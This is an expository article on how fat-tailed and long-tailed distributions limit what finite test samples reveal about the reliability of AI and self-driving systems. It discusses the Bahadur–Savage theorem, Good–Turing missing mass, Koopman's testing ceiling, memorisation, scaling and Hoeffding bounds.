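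The next record may also be much larger than the last. Values of a Pareto quantity above K average αK/(α−1), so a flood that beats the old record is on average three times as large as that record at α = 1.5 and eleven times as large at α = 1.1. If a Gaussian quantity has a typical record for a thousand draws, the next record is on average only 9 percent further from the mean.

The objection applies to expected losses and extremes, and much less to ordinary probabilities. By the Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, the largest gap between the sample's survival function and the true one shrinks to zero as n grows, for every distribution, and fat tails do not slow this down. With 10,000 draws, the gap is below 1.4 percentage points in 95 percent of samples. The insurer can therefore rely on its records to estimate the share of months with claims above 5 million. But an error of a thousandth of a percentage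 point in a tail probability can change the expected loss by any amount, if the losses there are large enough.

### The theorem of Bahadur and Savage

If the tail is known to be Pareto with a given exponent, one can calculate how much of the mean a sample is likely to miss. Without an assumption about the tail, the sample sets no upper limit on the missing part. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a general result of this kind for confidence intervals in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956). A valid 95 percent confidence interval for the mean is a range, calculated from the data by a fixed rule, that contains the true mean in at least 95 percent of samples, whichever permitted distribution produced them.

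A simple construction shows the difficulty. Take a process whose losses average 1 dollar per case, and change it in one respect: with probability one in a million, a case causes a loss of 10 million dollars instead of its usual loss. The mean rises by 10 dollars, to 11. The chance that 10,000 tests include the new event is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1 percent.

In the other 99 percent of samples, the changed process gives exactly the data that the original would have given.

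A valid 95 percent interval must contain 11 in at least 95 percent of samples from the changed process. Only 1 percent of those samples contain the new event, so the interval must also contain 11 in at least 94 percent of samples from the original process, whose mean is 1. The same argument applies to much larger means. An event with a probability of one in a billion and a loss of 10 trillion dollars raises the mean by 10,000 dollars, but only about one in 100,000 samples of 10,000 tests would include it. Making the event rarer and the loss larger can raise the mean to any level while making the event arbitrarily unlikely to appear in a sample. The upper end of a valid interval must therefore be infinite in at least 95 percent of samples.

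Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out the theorem in its general form. It applies to any class of distributions that meets three conditions:

- Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
- Every real number is the mean of some distribution in the class.
- Any mixture of two distributions in the class also belongs to it.

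A valid 95 percent confidence set for such a class must contain any given real number with a probability of at least 95 percent, whatever the true distribution. The theorem also covers sequential procedures, in which the tester decides after each case whether to continue. A procedure can still estimate the mean with a single number, but no error bar calculated from the data can be guaranteed to exceed the estimate's expected error with even a 1 percent probability.

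Knowing that the variance is finite is not enough, because the class of all distributions with a finite variance meets the three conditions. Adding the 10-million-dollar event to a distribution with a finite variance keeps the variance finite, but making the loss large enough can change the mean by any amount.

### Losses that cannot be negative

Losses usually have a known minimum of zero, so the second condition fails. Rare events can still raise the mean without limit, but they can lower it only by a limited amount. Zhu and Duchi (2026) explain in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* that a known minimum makes it possible to compute a valid lower bound on the mean without assuming anything about the upper tail.

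One test of the claim that the mean loss is at most 1 resembles a series of bets against it. The bettor starts with 1 dollar and stakes a fraction t of their current wealth on each case. A loss of x multiplies the wealth by 1 − t + tx. If the claim is true, the expected wealth never exceeds 1 dollar, so the chance of ending with 20 dollars or more is at most 5 percent. Ending with that much is therefore evidence against the claim. Zhu and Duchi prove that this 5 percent limit still holds if the bettor chooses the best t after seeing all the data, as Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003. Repeating the test for other values of the mean gives a lower bound on the mean loss.

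The 95 percent lower bound on the mean loss is conservative. If 10,000 tests produce one loss of 10 million dollars and no other losses, the sample average is 1,000 dollars, but the bound is only about 19 dollars. Even 19 dollars is too high if the process causes that loss once in a million cases and no other loss, because the true mean is then 10 dollars. A 95 percent bound may fail in up to 5 percent of samples, and this would be one of them.

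A valid upper bound on the average loss requires a further assumption about the upper tail, such as a known maximum loss or a known limit on the variance. Without one, a test that passes unsafe processes at most 5 percent of the time will also pass any given safe process at most 5 percent of the time, because a rare, large loss could make the safe process unsafe without appearing in the data. Without such an assumption, testing can therefore show that a process is dangerous on average, but not that it is safe.

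### What an assumption can restore

For any fixed distribution with a finite variance, the standard interval becomes accurate as the sample grows, so the theorem does not imply that every interval in use is wrong. But the sample size needed depends on the unknown distribution, so no single size is sufficient for all of them. The theorem does not apply to the median, which has valid intervals at any reasonable sample size, however heavy the tail is.

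*Median Regularity and Honest Inference* (2022) connects the existence of valid intervals with the tendency of estimates to err in one direction. An estimator is median-unbiased if it is at least as high as the truth in half of all samples and at least as low in half. Its median bias measures how far it departs from this condition. A non-trivial interval that is valid at a given sample size requires an estimator whose median bias has a suitable bound. For the mean, no such bound exists without further assumptions. In the example above, the sample average of the changed process falls below the true mean in about 99 percent of samples if ordinary losses are small, and this share can be made arbitrarily close to 100 percent with rarer events.

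A known upper limit on losses makes inference about the mean possible again, because it limits how much a rare event can add to that mean. If no loss can exceed 1,000 dollars, a one-in-a-million event raises the mean by at most a tenth of a cent. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, assume known limits so that their intervals are valid at every sample size. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), which covers methods meant to work for any distribution, uses the theorem to justify analyzing averages only of bounded quantities.

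A known limit on the variance or another moment also works, but it has to be a number fixed in advance. *Can we have it all?* (2025) obtains valid intervals for a mean from restrictions on moments. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) points out that the necessary width of an interval grows without bound as the permitted standard deviation σ increases without bound. The one-in-a-million loss of 10 million dollars has a standard deviation of about 10,000 dollars, so assuming σ is at most 1,000 dollars rules it out.

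Even when a moment is bounded, rare events determine how narrow a confidence interval for the mean can be. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) compares two distributions that share all but a fraction log(1/δ)/(2n) of their probability. With 10,000 draws and δ set to 1 percent, that fraction is about one case in 4,300. The whole sample comes from the shared part with probability at least δ, so no test can reliably separate the two distributions, although their means differ. A valid interval must be wide enough to allow for this difference.

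The third option is to assume a shape for the tail. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a known minimum, moderate losses can be used to estimate α, which determines the mean, including the contribution from losses larger than any observed. Taleb recommends this over using the sample average. However, it would not reveal the 10-million-dollar event, because that event does not come from the Pareto distribution that produced the other losses.

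The sample cannot confirm these assumptions. In 99 percent of cases, 10,000 tests of the changed process give the same sample variance and the same largest loss as 10,000 tests of the original. Chen notes that, as with the mean, no upper limit calculated from the data for the variance or the highest possible loss has a guaranteed chance of being correct. Support for a ceiling or a variance limit has to come from outside the sample, for example from an insurance contract that caps each payment. A pass-or-fail score needs no such support for its ceiling, because the loss on each case is at most 1 by definition.

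## Why do unusual cases keep turning up?

A pass-or-fail score limits the loss on each case, but not the number of kinds of failure. Corner cases can be common as a group even when each one is rare. Koopman's essay on self-driving cars, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, mentions stop signs at naval air stations where drivers give way to crossing jet fighters. Very few cars will ever encounter one, but roads have so many such oddities that a large fleet can encounter some every day.

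The tail here is a ranking of kinds of case, from the most common to the rarest. These kinds have no variance, because a jet-fighter crossing is not a number. The reason new kinds keep turning up is therefore different from the reason the average of Cauchy draws keeps jumping, and a system can have either problem without the other. For example, an insurer that covers only fire may face damage of almost any size, while an image classifier may face millions of kinds of picture and lose at most one point on each.

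The computer scientist Hector Levesque used long tails to argue against the common practice of building intelligent systems by handling the most frequent cases first, then refining the system until it copes with perhaps 99.9 percent of cases. In *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), a Nautilus extract from his book of that name, he calls a distribution long-tailed if it has events that are "extremely rare individually but remain significant overall".

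That definition fits kinds of case, but Levesque's worked example is about sizes. He imagines a trillion numbers, most of them tiny. About one in a thousand is near 1 million, one in a million is near 10 billion, and one in a billion is near 100 trillion. As someone samples from them, the average settles near 1,000, then jumps to about 10,000, and much later to about 100,000. Values that are a thousand times rarer are 10,000 times larger, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.75, so the mean would be infinite if the pattern never ended. Having many kinds of rare case cannot by itself make the average jump like this. On a pass-or-fail score, a system that handles 99.9 percent of cases has an error rate of 0.1 percent, however many kinds make up the remainder. Levesque's warning that such a system may be doing badly applies if failures on the remaining cases are severe as well as rare.

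### The share of cases of an unseen kind

The missing mass is the probability that the next case is of a kind absent from the sample so far. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed a way to estimate it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts, and Good published it in 1953. For a sample of n cases, the Good–Turing estimate is

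missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once)/n.

To see why this works, we can remove one of the n cases at random. Its kind is missing from the other n − 1 cases exactly when it appears only once in the full sample. The share of cases whose kind appears only once is therefore the chance that a case is new relative to n − 1 others.

A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n cases with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 cases.

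Suppose the k-th commonest kind has a probability proportional to k^(−1.5). The probabilities add up to 1 if the constant is 0.383, so the commonest kind makes up 38 percent of cases and the hundredth commonest 0.038 percent. For large n, the expected missing mass is close to 0.94·n^(−1/3):

| Cases observed | Kinds seen | Kinds seen exactly once | New cases of an unseen kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 140 | 94 | 9.4% |
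| 1,000,000 | about 14,000 | 9,400 | 0.94% |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 1,400,000 | 940,000 | 0.094% |

A thousand times as much data reduces the missing mass, the probability that the next case is of a kind not yet seen, only tenfold. At every sample size, about two thirds of the kinds seen so far have appeared only once. A service tested on a million cases that then handles 100 million a day would meet about 940,000 cases a day of kinds that were not in the test.

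The average of Pareto losses with a tail exponent of 1.5 also converges at the rate n^(−1/3), because the two calculations have the same form. But the 1.5 in this example is a power in a ranking of kinds rather than a tail exponent.

All these figures depend on what counts as a kind. If two photographs belong to the same kind only when every pixel matches, every photograph is new and the missing mass is 100 percent. If the only kinds are "day" and "night", the missing mass falls to zero almost at once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimation to machine learning systems in use, treats the choice of kinds as a key step because the kinds have to capture the differences that affect reliability. It also sets a threshold for how much data each kind needs. In the k^(−1.5) example, if a model needs five examples of a kind to handle it, about 18 percent of new cases still lack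 enough support after 1,000 observations, compared with 9.4 percent if one example is enough.

### When the estimate is reliable

For any distribution, the typical error of the Good–Turing estimate is at most about 1/√n, or one percentage point after 10,000 cases. That bound is little help if the missing mass is only a hundredth of a percentage point. A tester would then want the estimate to be within, say, 10 percent of the true value.

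Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove that no estimator of the missing mass can guarantee an arbitrarily small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample. Their proof uses kinds with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and splits each kind after the first into two variants, one three times as common as the other. It is unknown which is which. A sample that contains one variant of a pair but not the other, and nothing rarer than that pair, looks the same whichever variant is more common, yet the missing mass is 40 percent higher if the more common one is absent. The theorem guarantees only a small failure, a relative error above 0.01 percent with a probability above 0.01 percent, but Mossel and Ohannessian did not seriously try to sharpen these figures.

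The Good–Turing estimate does badly when each kind is half as common as the one before. A sample contains on average about 1.4 kinds seen exactly once, whether it has a thousand cases or a million. About 19 percent of samples contain none, so the estimate is zero even though unseen kinds always remain. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that this failure occurs mainly with very light tails.

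With a power-law ranking, the number of kinds seen once keeps growing, and chance variation becomes smaller relative to that number. In the k^(−1.5) example, the standard error of the estimate is about 12 percent of the missing mass after 1,000 cases and 1.2 percent after a million. Ohannessian and Dahleh proved in 2012 that, with enough cases, the estimate reaches any given relative accuracy if the frequencies have a regular power-law tail. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) adds a rate of convergence, which is n^(−1/3) in this example, apart from slowly changing factors.

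A regular fat tail of kinds thus makes the missing mass larger but easier to estimate. Mossel and Ohannessian go further and describe heavy tails as "both necessary and sufficient" for estimating the probabilities of rare events. "Necessary" is too strong, because they also show that a light tail can be learned if its mathematical form is known. Even an accurate estimate gives only the probability of meeting something new, not what the unseen kinds are or how much damage they would do.

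### Koopman's ceiling on fixing failures

Developers often improve a driving system by testing it on the road, recording its failures and fixing their causes. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argued that a heavy tail of causes limits how much this helps. He compared two systems that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles, one with 100 possible surprises and the other with 100,000. A billion miles of testing would reveal all of the 100, about ten times each, but only 1 percent of the 100,000. Fixing that 1 percent would raise the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

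Suppose two systems each fail once per 10,000 miles, and developers fix every cause when it first appears, without creating new faults. The first system has 10 causes, each producing a failure once per 100,000 miles. On average, the last of them appears after about 290,000 miles, and each has a 1 in 22,000 chance of staying hidden for a million miles. The second system has 100,000 causes, each producing a failure once per billion miles. A million miles of testing reveals about 100 of them, and fixing those leaves about 99.9 percent of the failure rate, so the system then fails once per 10,010 miles.

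Real causes are unlikely to be equally frequent, so it helps to add a third system with the same initial failure rate, whose causes follow the k^(−1.5) ranking. The table gives the share of the original failure rate that remains after testing and fixing:

| Causes | After 1 million miles | After 100 million miles | After 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, equally frequent | 0.005% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
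| Ranked by k^(−1.5) | 20% | 4.4% | 0.94% |
| 100,000, equally frequent | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |

With ranked causes, testing improves the system quickly at first and then more and more slowly. With 100,000 equal causes, the first hundred million miles of testing achieve almost nothing, but ten billion miles remove nearly all the failures. Koopman's ceiling is therefore lowest when most failures come from causes too rare to appear during the test. His slides do not measure how many real causes are this rare, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in the title of the slide about the real world.

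A failure log can help tell the systems apart. If the developers record failures for a million miles without fixing anything, the system with 10 causes and the one with 100,000 both fail about 100 times. Each of the 10 causes accounts for about ten failures in the first system, while there is a 95 percent chance that all 100 failures in the second have different causes. In that case, the Good–Turing estimate of the share of future failures from new causes is close to zero for the first system and 100 percent for the second.

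### Rare cases in training data

Rarity also slows learning. A neural network is trained by repeatedly estimating the gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters, from a batch of examples. Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that nothing dangerous happens on most stretches of road, so most examples add noise to this estimate without adding any information about safety.

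Liu and Feng assume that only a share ρ of the examples is informative, that the gradients from the others average to zero, and that gradients are about equally large in both groups. Under these assumptions, counting the uninformative gradients as zero would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of at least 1/ρ. If one example in a million is informative, ordinary training needs at least a million times as much data for the same precision. Liu and Feng acknowledge that the assumption of equally large gradients is most plausible early in training.

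This "curse of rarity" differs from the older "curse of dimensionality", in which the data required grow exponentially with the number of variables. Unlike Koopman's ceiling, it can arise from a single rare kind of event. Selecting the informative examples is difficult, though, because a system has to learn from near misses as well as crashes.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that successful models memorise individual training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones, because many cases belong to rare subpopulations. In his model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle, and the frequencies of these subpopulations have a long tail. A learner with only one example of a subpopulation cannot tell how common that subpopulation is. Memorising the example's label improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation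 if it makes up about 1/n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples, but brings almost no benefit if it is far rarer. Under a long tail, subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n add up to a substantial share of cases, so the learner does best to memorise every example that is the only one from its subpopulation.

Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the frequency of the kth most common proportional to 1/k. About 17 percent of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, so by the Good–Turing argument, about 17 percent of new cases come from subpopulations missing from the training data. The best learner can only guess on those cases. With ten equally common classes, it guesses wrong nine times in ten, which gives an overall error rate of about 15 percent. A learner that fails to memorise the single examples has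 an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later experiments supported this account for images and text, but that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply a similar count to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model, one trained only to reproduce the distribution of text, to state false birthdays at least 20 percent of the time. The bound need not hold for a system trained further to answer "I don't know".

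### Rare cases with a common cause

Feldman's argument concerns cases that a learner cannot get right without having seen something similar. Many unseen cases are not like that, because different rare cases can share a cause, so one improvement can fix many unseen kinds. Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A pedestrian in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a yellow vest are different corner cases, but more examples of yellow clothing might fix both. Koopman had already accepted in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations would help. The missing mass is therefore an upper limit on the error rate from unseen kinds, and the actual rate can be far lower.

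Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, tested a version of this idea. They trained networks to add three handwritten digits, using a dataset in which 9 was the rarest. Most of the test combinations with a 9 never appeared in training. A network that processed each digit separately and then combined the results was still accurate, while one that processed all three images together did much worse. The first network needed to learn only ten digits and one rule to cover a thousand combinations. In another experiment, the rare items were characters that each appeared only once in training. Networks that could combine parts handled new pairs of these characters if they had memorised the single examples.

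Addition suits this approach because each digit contributes the same amount whatever the others are. Traffic is less regular because the correct response depends on how familiar people and objects relate to each other. In Koopman's example, a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign. A car should stop, wait for the pedestrian to let go and cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a car with 100 subsystems whose remaining failures come from interactions among half a dozen of them. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six subsystems out of 100, so even a tiny proportion of harmful combinations would be too many to fix one by one.

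Even when a single rule covers every case, a model may not apply it consistently. In a simple cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, decoding works the same way for every message. Yet *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13 percent when it was an improbable string of words. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained for reasoning, did much better than GPT-4 on improbable answers, but its accuracy still fell from 92 percent on the most probable answers to 47 percent on the least probable, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show* (2024).

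Adding examples does not always fix a known problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses. He doubts that developers will solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future, and notes that operators already rely on remote human assistants for situations the software cannot handle. This works only if the software detects that it needs help, and learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar cases.

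### Larger models and the tail

One theory predicts that larger models cover more of the tail but never all of it. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn separate skills, starting with those used most often in the training data. If the frequencies follow a power law, the remaining loss falls as a power of the model's size. They found tentative evidence of such frequencies in language models. Under the k^(−1.5) ranking, the skills beyond the K-th account for about 0.77/√K of all uses. A model that learns a million skills instead of 10,000 therefore reduces the uncovered share from 0.77 percent to 0.077 percent.

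Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured something similar for obscure facts, with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Among 93 models of known size, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points. The gain was about 30 points in the fourth tier but only 2 in the seventh and hardest. The best models answered 22 to 28 percent of the questions in that tier correctly, partly through lucky guesses. Scores there are low partly because Li built the tier from questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro, his strongest reference model, got wrong.

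Newer models answered hardly more questions correctly than older models of the same size. Between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, Li cites earlier work in which the size needed for a given level of general capability halved about every three and a half months. Li chose facts that nobody can derive from other facts, so better reasoning cannot cover many of them at once. The study has a single author, who works at a company, and models that decline to answer more often score lower even if they could answer as many questions correctly. It tests recall of facts, so it does not show how larger models handle unusual situations in which reasoning could help.

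More training data can also help. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared small language models of the same size and found that those trained on 100 million words handled the rarest words better than those trained on 10 million. It left open how data and model size interact. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey the wider literature in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and conclude that scaling has improved average performance but that failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge persist. They add that current evaluation practices tend to hide these failures.

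## When does a fat tail undermine a model's test score?

Fat tails make some of the estimates from a test set unreliable, but not the estimate of the error rate. The machine-learning researcher Filip Piekniewski argues that for some problems, larger models and more data cannot remove the remaining errors, because sampling itself fails when tails are fat. If he is right, a good test score is weak evidence that a model is reliable.

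### Piekniewski's argument

Piekniewski argued on Twitter in August 2022 that a sample can reveal almost everything about a distribution with a finite variance but very little about a fat-tailed one, whose average settles slowly or never. He thought it conceivable that the images that would count as corner cases for a self-driving car have a fat-tailed distribution, and assumed for the sake of argument that they do. In that case, no sample would show what a typical corner case looks like. However many had been collected, the next one would almost certainly resemble none of them, so training a network on known corner cases would fail. He described this kind of training as the foundation of Tesla's self-driving programme.

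Piekniewski (2017), in *When the tail is bigger than the dog*, contrasted the "domesticated" randomness of the Gaussian with the "wild" randomness of the Cauchy, and suggested that nearly all current approaches to AI can handle only the domesticated kind. His April 2024 essay, *Fat tails are weird*, adds an experiment in which a simple learning rule goes wrong on Cauchy data. It also claims that learning to label static images leaves a "tail" of silly mistakes.

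The opening contrast is too sharp. Even with a finite variance, a sample can miss a rare event that changes the mean, and even with a fat tail, it gives good estimates of ordinary probabilities. Fat tails cause trouble when someone averages unbounded values, so it matters which quantity has the fat tail:

- **Input values**, such as the payments that a fraud detector examines.
- **Frequencies of kinds of case**, where a long list of rare kinds makes up a substantial share of the total.
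- **Losses**, where a few failures do most of the damage.

For corner-case images, the fat tail is in how often each kind of image occurs. Every pixel value lies between fixed limits, so it has a finite mean and variance, and the average of many corner-case images converges at the usual 1/√n rate, though that average would be a useless blur. Piekniewski may well be right that there is no typical corner case, but the reason would be the variety of corner cases, not infinite variance.

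### The error rate

An error rate is the average of a tester's records, 1 for each case the model fails and 0 for each it passes. If the model fails with probability p, each record has mean p and variance p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4 whatever the distribution of the inputs. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) is highly critical of pass-or-fail scores but confirms that the average of n such records approaches a Gaussian with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n), even when the underlying quantity is fat-tailed.

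Suppose a classifier uses the sign of a draw to decide whether it came from a Cauchy distribution centred at −1 or one centred at 1. It is wrong whenever a draw lands more than one unit from its own distribution's centre in the direction of the other, which happens with probability 1/4. Neither distribution has a mean, yet 10,000 test cases are enough to estimate the 25 percent error rate with a standard error of only 0.43 percentage points.

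An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a guarantee for every sample size. If A is the average of n independent values between 0 and 1, each with mean p, then

P(|A − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

The proof starts from a bound on an exponential. For any value X between 0 and 1 and any positive s, the mean of e^(s(X − p)) is at most e^(s²/8). These means multiply when independent values are added. A positive quantity with mean M reaches a level c with probability at most M/c, so

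P(A − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(ns²/8) · e^(−snt).

Setting s = 4t makes the right-hand side e^(−2nt²), and allowing for errors in both directions doubles it. The proof fails for a loss with a power-law tail, because the mean of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive s.

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, the inequality requires

n = log(40)/(2 · 0.01²) ≈ 18,400.

About 18,400 independent cases are enough for any error rate and any distribution of inputs. This guarantee covers one model, chosen before the test. If developers compare 1,000 models on the same cases, they need about 53,000 cases for all 1,000 error rates to be this accurate at once.

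A long tail of rare kinds of case does not weaken the guarantee either, as long as the test samples cases at the frequencies at which they occur in use. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to k^(−1.5), and a model handles every kind it saw in training but fails on all others. After 1,000 training cases, its error rate is about 9.4 percent. A fresh test set of 18,400 cases measures that rate to within a percentage point, even though it misses many of the kinds that will cause failures in use. A million training cases would cut the error rate tenfold, so Piekniewski is wrong that the size of the training sample makes no difference, though he is right that new kinds keep turning up.

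*Fat tails are weird* also warns that real systems can behave like Gaussian ones for years and then change abruptly. A stock index does this when a bank fails and investors sell everything at once. Such changes are a serious problem for any test, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If 2 percent of later cases come from untested conditions, the error rate can be up to 2 percentage points higher than in the tested conditions. But a change of conditions would make the estimate just as inaccurate if every distribution were Gaussian.

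### Rare failures

Measuring a failure rate to within one percentage point is far too coarse for a system that seldom fails. A model that fails once in 100,000 cases has an 83 percent chance of getting through 18,400 tests without a failure. For a model that fails once in a million cases, the chance is 98 percent. The two models would usually get the same score, but over 100 million cases a day, the first would fail about 1,000 times and the second about 100 times.

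A more useful measure here is the relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the rate itself:

√(p(1 − p)/n)/p ≈ 1/√(np).

If a model fails at rate p, a test of n cases should produce about np failures. Estimating p with a relative standard error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, which takes about 10 million cases when p is 1 in 100,000. If each case is recorded as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, dividing the records by p gives them a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1/p, or 100,000 in this example. Rare failures therefore slow the estimate much as a fat tail would, even though the variance is finite.

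Hoeffding's inequality is also looser than necessary for low error rates, because it allows for the largest possible variance. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri, 2013) gives bounds that tighten as the observed error rate falls. If a model fails 10 tests out of 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 1.3 percent on its error rate with 95 percent confidence, while the paper's bound gives 0.41 percent.

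### Severe failures

An error rate gives every failure the same weight. Suppose two models each fail in 1 percent of cases, and the cost of a failure has a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1,000 dollars. The tail exponent is 3 for one model and 1.1 for the other. Their median failures cost 1,260 and 1,880 dollars, so someone who inspected a few failures of each would see little difference, but their expected losses are 15 and 110 dollars per case. As the second exponent falls towards 1, the expected loss grows without limit, while the error rate stays at 1 percent and the median failure stays below 2,000 dollars.

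Taleb measures this gap by comparing the expected loss from all events above a level K with K times the probability of exceeding K, which counts every such event as a loss of exactly K. For a thin-tailed distribution, the two are nearly equal when K is large, but for a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, the first is 11 times the second.

One of his examples is a fund that earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's price movement. The fund forecasts an average movement below 1. If the price moves by 1 on each of five days and doesn't move on the next two, the fund gains 2. If the price doesn't move for six days and then moves by 5, the fund loses 18. The average movement is 0.71 in both weeks, so the forecast is correct both times.

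The more dangerous of two systems can get the better pass-or-fail score. Taleb points out that a log-normal quantity with a fixed mean is less likely to exceed that mean when σ is larger. Suppose two systems cause log-normal losses averaging 100 dollars per case, and a test counts any loss above 100 dollars as a failure. The system with σ = 1 fails 31 percent of the time, and the system with σ = 3 fails 6.7 percent of the time. If every loss of the second system were four times as large, its expected loss would be 400 dollars, but it would still fail only 15 percent of the time.

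Taleb concludes that risk managers should never work with probabilities alone. In a later exchange with him, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, defended research on forecasting the probabilities of events and called the choice between that and the study of extreme risks a false one. There is a mathematical link between the two, because the expected value of a non-negative loss X is the area under its survival function:

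E[X] = ∫ S(x) dx from 0 to infinity.

S(x) is how often the loss exceeds x, and whether a loss exceeds x is a yes-or-no question. The answers at enough different thresholds therefore determine the expected loss. Taleb objects that an open-ended loss would need infinitely many thresholds. How much this matters depends on how fat the tail is. For the fire insurer, whose tail exponent is 1.5, thresholds up to $100 million account for $2.8 million of the $3 million mean monthly claim. With an exponent of 1.1, they would account for only $4.7 million of $11 million.

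### Losses with a ceiling

If no loss can exceed L, the expected loss can be estimated from a finite sample with a guaranteed error. Dividing every loss by L brings it between 0 and 1, and a tolerance of t becomes t/L. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

n = L² · log(2/δ)/(2t²)

cases, where δ is the allowed chance of a larger error. With losses of up to 1,000 dollars, a tolerance of 1 dollar and 95 percent confidence, that is about 1.8 million cases. If the ceiling is 1 million dollars, the same tolerance requires 1.8 trillion.

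The L² comes from the worst case, in which half of all cases cost nothing and the other half cost the full L. Most systems have far lower variance. If losses cannot exceed 1,000 dollars and average 1 dollar, their variance is at most about 1,000, compared with 250,000 in the worst case. About 9,800 cases are then enough under Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, and about 25,000 under versions that use the sample variance. If the mean stays at 1 dollar, these numbers grow in proportion to L rather than L², but a ceiling of 1 billion dollars would still require about 10 billion cases under Bernstein's inequality.

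Most theoretical guarantees for learned models also assume that the loss is bounded. Cortes and colleagues call this assumption convenient but "typically unrelated to the statistical nature of the problem". They assume instead that the mean of X^q is finite for some q above 1, where X is the loss. For q up to 2, the gap between the average loss on a sample of n and the expected loss then shrinks roughly as n^(−(1−1/q)). A single average converges at the same rate, with the tail exponent in place of q, but their result holds for all the models in a suitably limited class at once.

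The limit on how far the sample average can exceed the expected loss uses only the mean of X^q in the sample, so here too the data alone can show that the expected loss is high. The data alone can't show that it is low, because the limit on how far the expected loss can exceed the sample average depends on the true mean of X^q, which losses outside the sample may dominate.

### The dividing-point experiment

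The experiment in *Fat tails are weird* concerns training. Piekniewski draws equal numbers of samples from two distributions, one centred at −1 and the other at 1. The program has to find the point that best separates them, which by symmetry is zero. It starts with a guess θ and pulls it towards each sample x. In its simplest form, the update is

θ ← θ + η(x − θ),

where η is a learning rate that shrinks over time. With two Gaussians, θ settles at zero. With two Cauchys, it settles at a different, arbitrary value in every run. Piekniewski suggests that a weight deep inside a neural network could behave in the same way.

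The update fails because θ is a weighted average of the samples, apart from a remnant of the initial guess, and the samples come from a distribution with no mean. If η is 1/t at step t, then θ is the plain average of the samples. The average of equal numbers of draws from these two Cauchys is itself a Cauchy centred at zero with scale 1, however many draws there are. Other weights that add up to 1 do not reduce this scale. θ settles only if η shrinks fast enough, and its final value then depends heavily on which large samples came early.

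If θ is the plain average, it ends up more than one unit from zero in half of all runs, which raises the error rate. That rate is 25 percent at θ = 0, 32 percent at θ = 1 and 49.7 percent at θ = 10, where the classifier does hardly better than guessing. The error rate has a clear minimum at zero, but the update follows the slope of the squared error, and with Cauchy data the expected squared error is infinite at every θ. Piekniewski's comparison to a flat landscape with almost no slope to follow therefore does not quite fit.

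The update also ignores which distribution each sample came from, so it would train a classifier poorly even on Gaussian data. Suppose both distributions are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and nine samples in ten come from the one centred at 1. The dividing point settles at 0.8, where the error rate is 38 percent, but the best dividing point is −1.1, where it is 7 percent.

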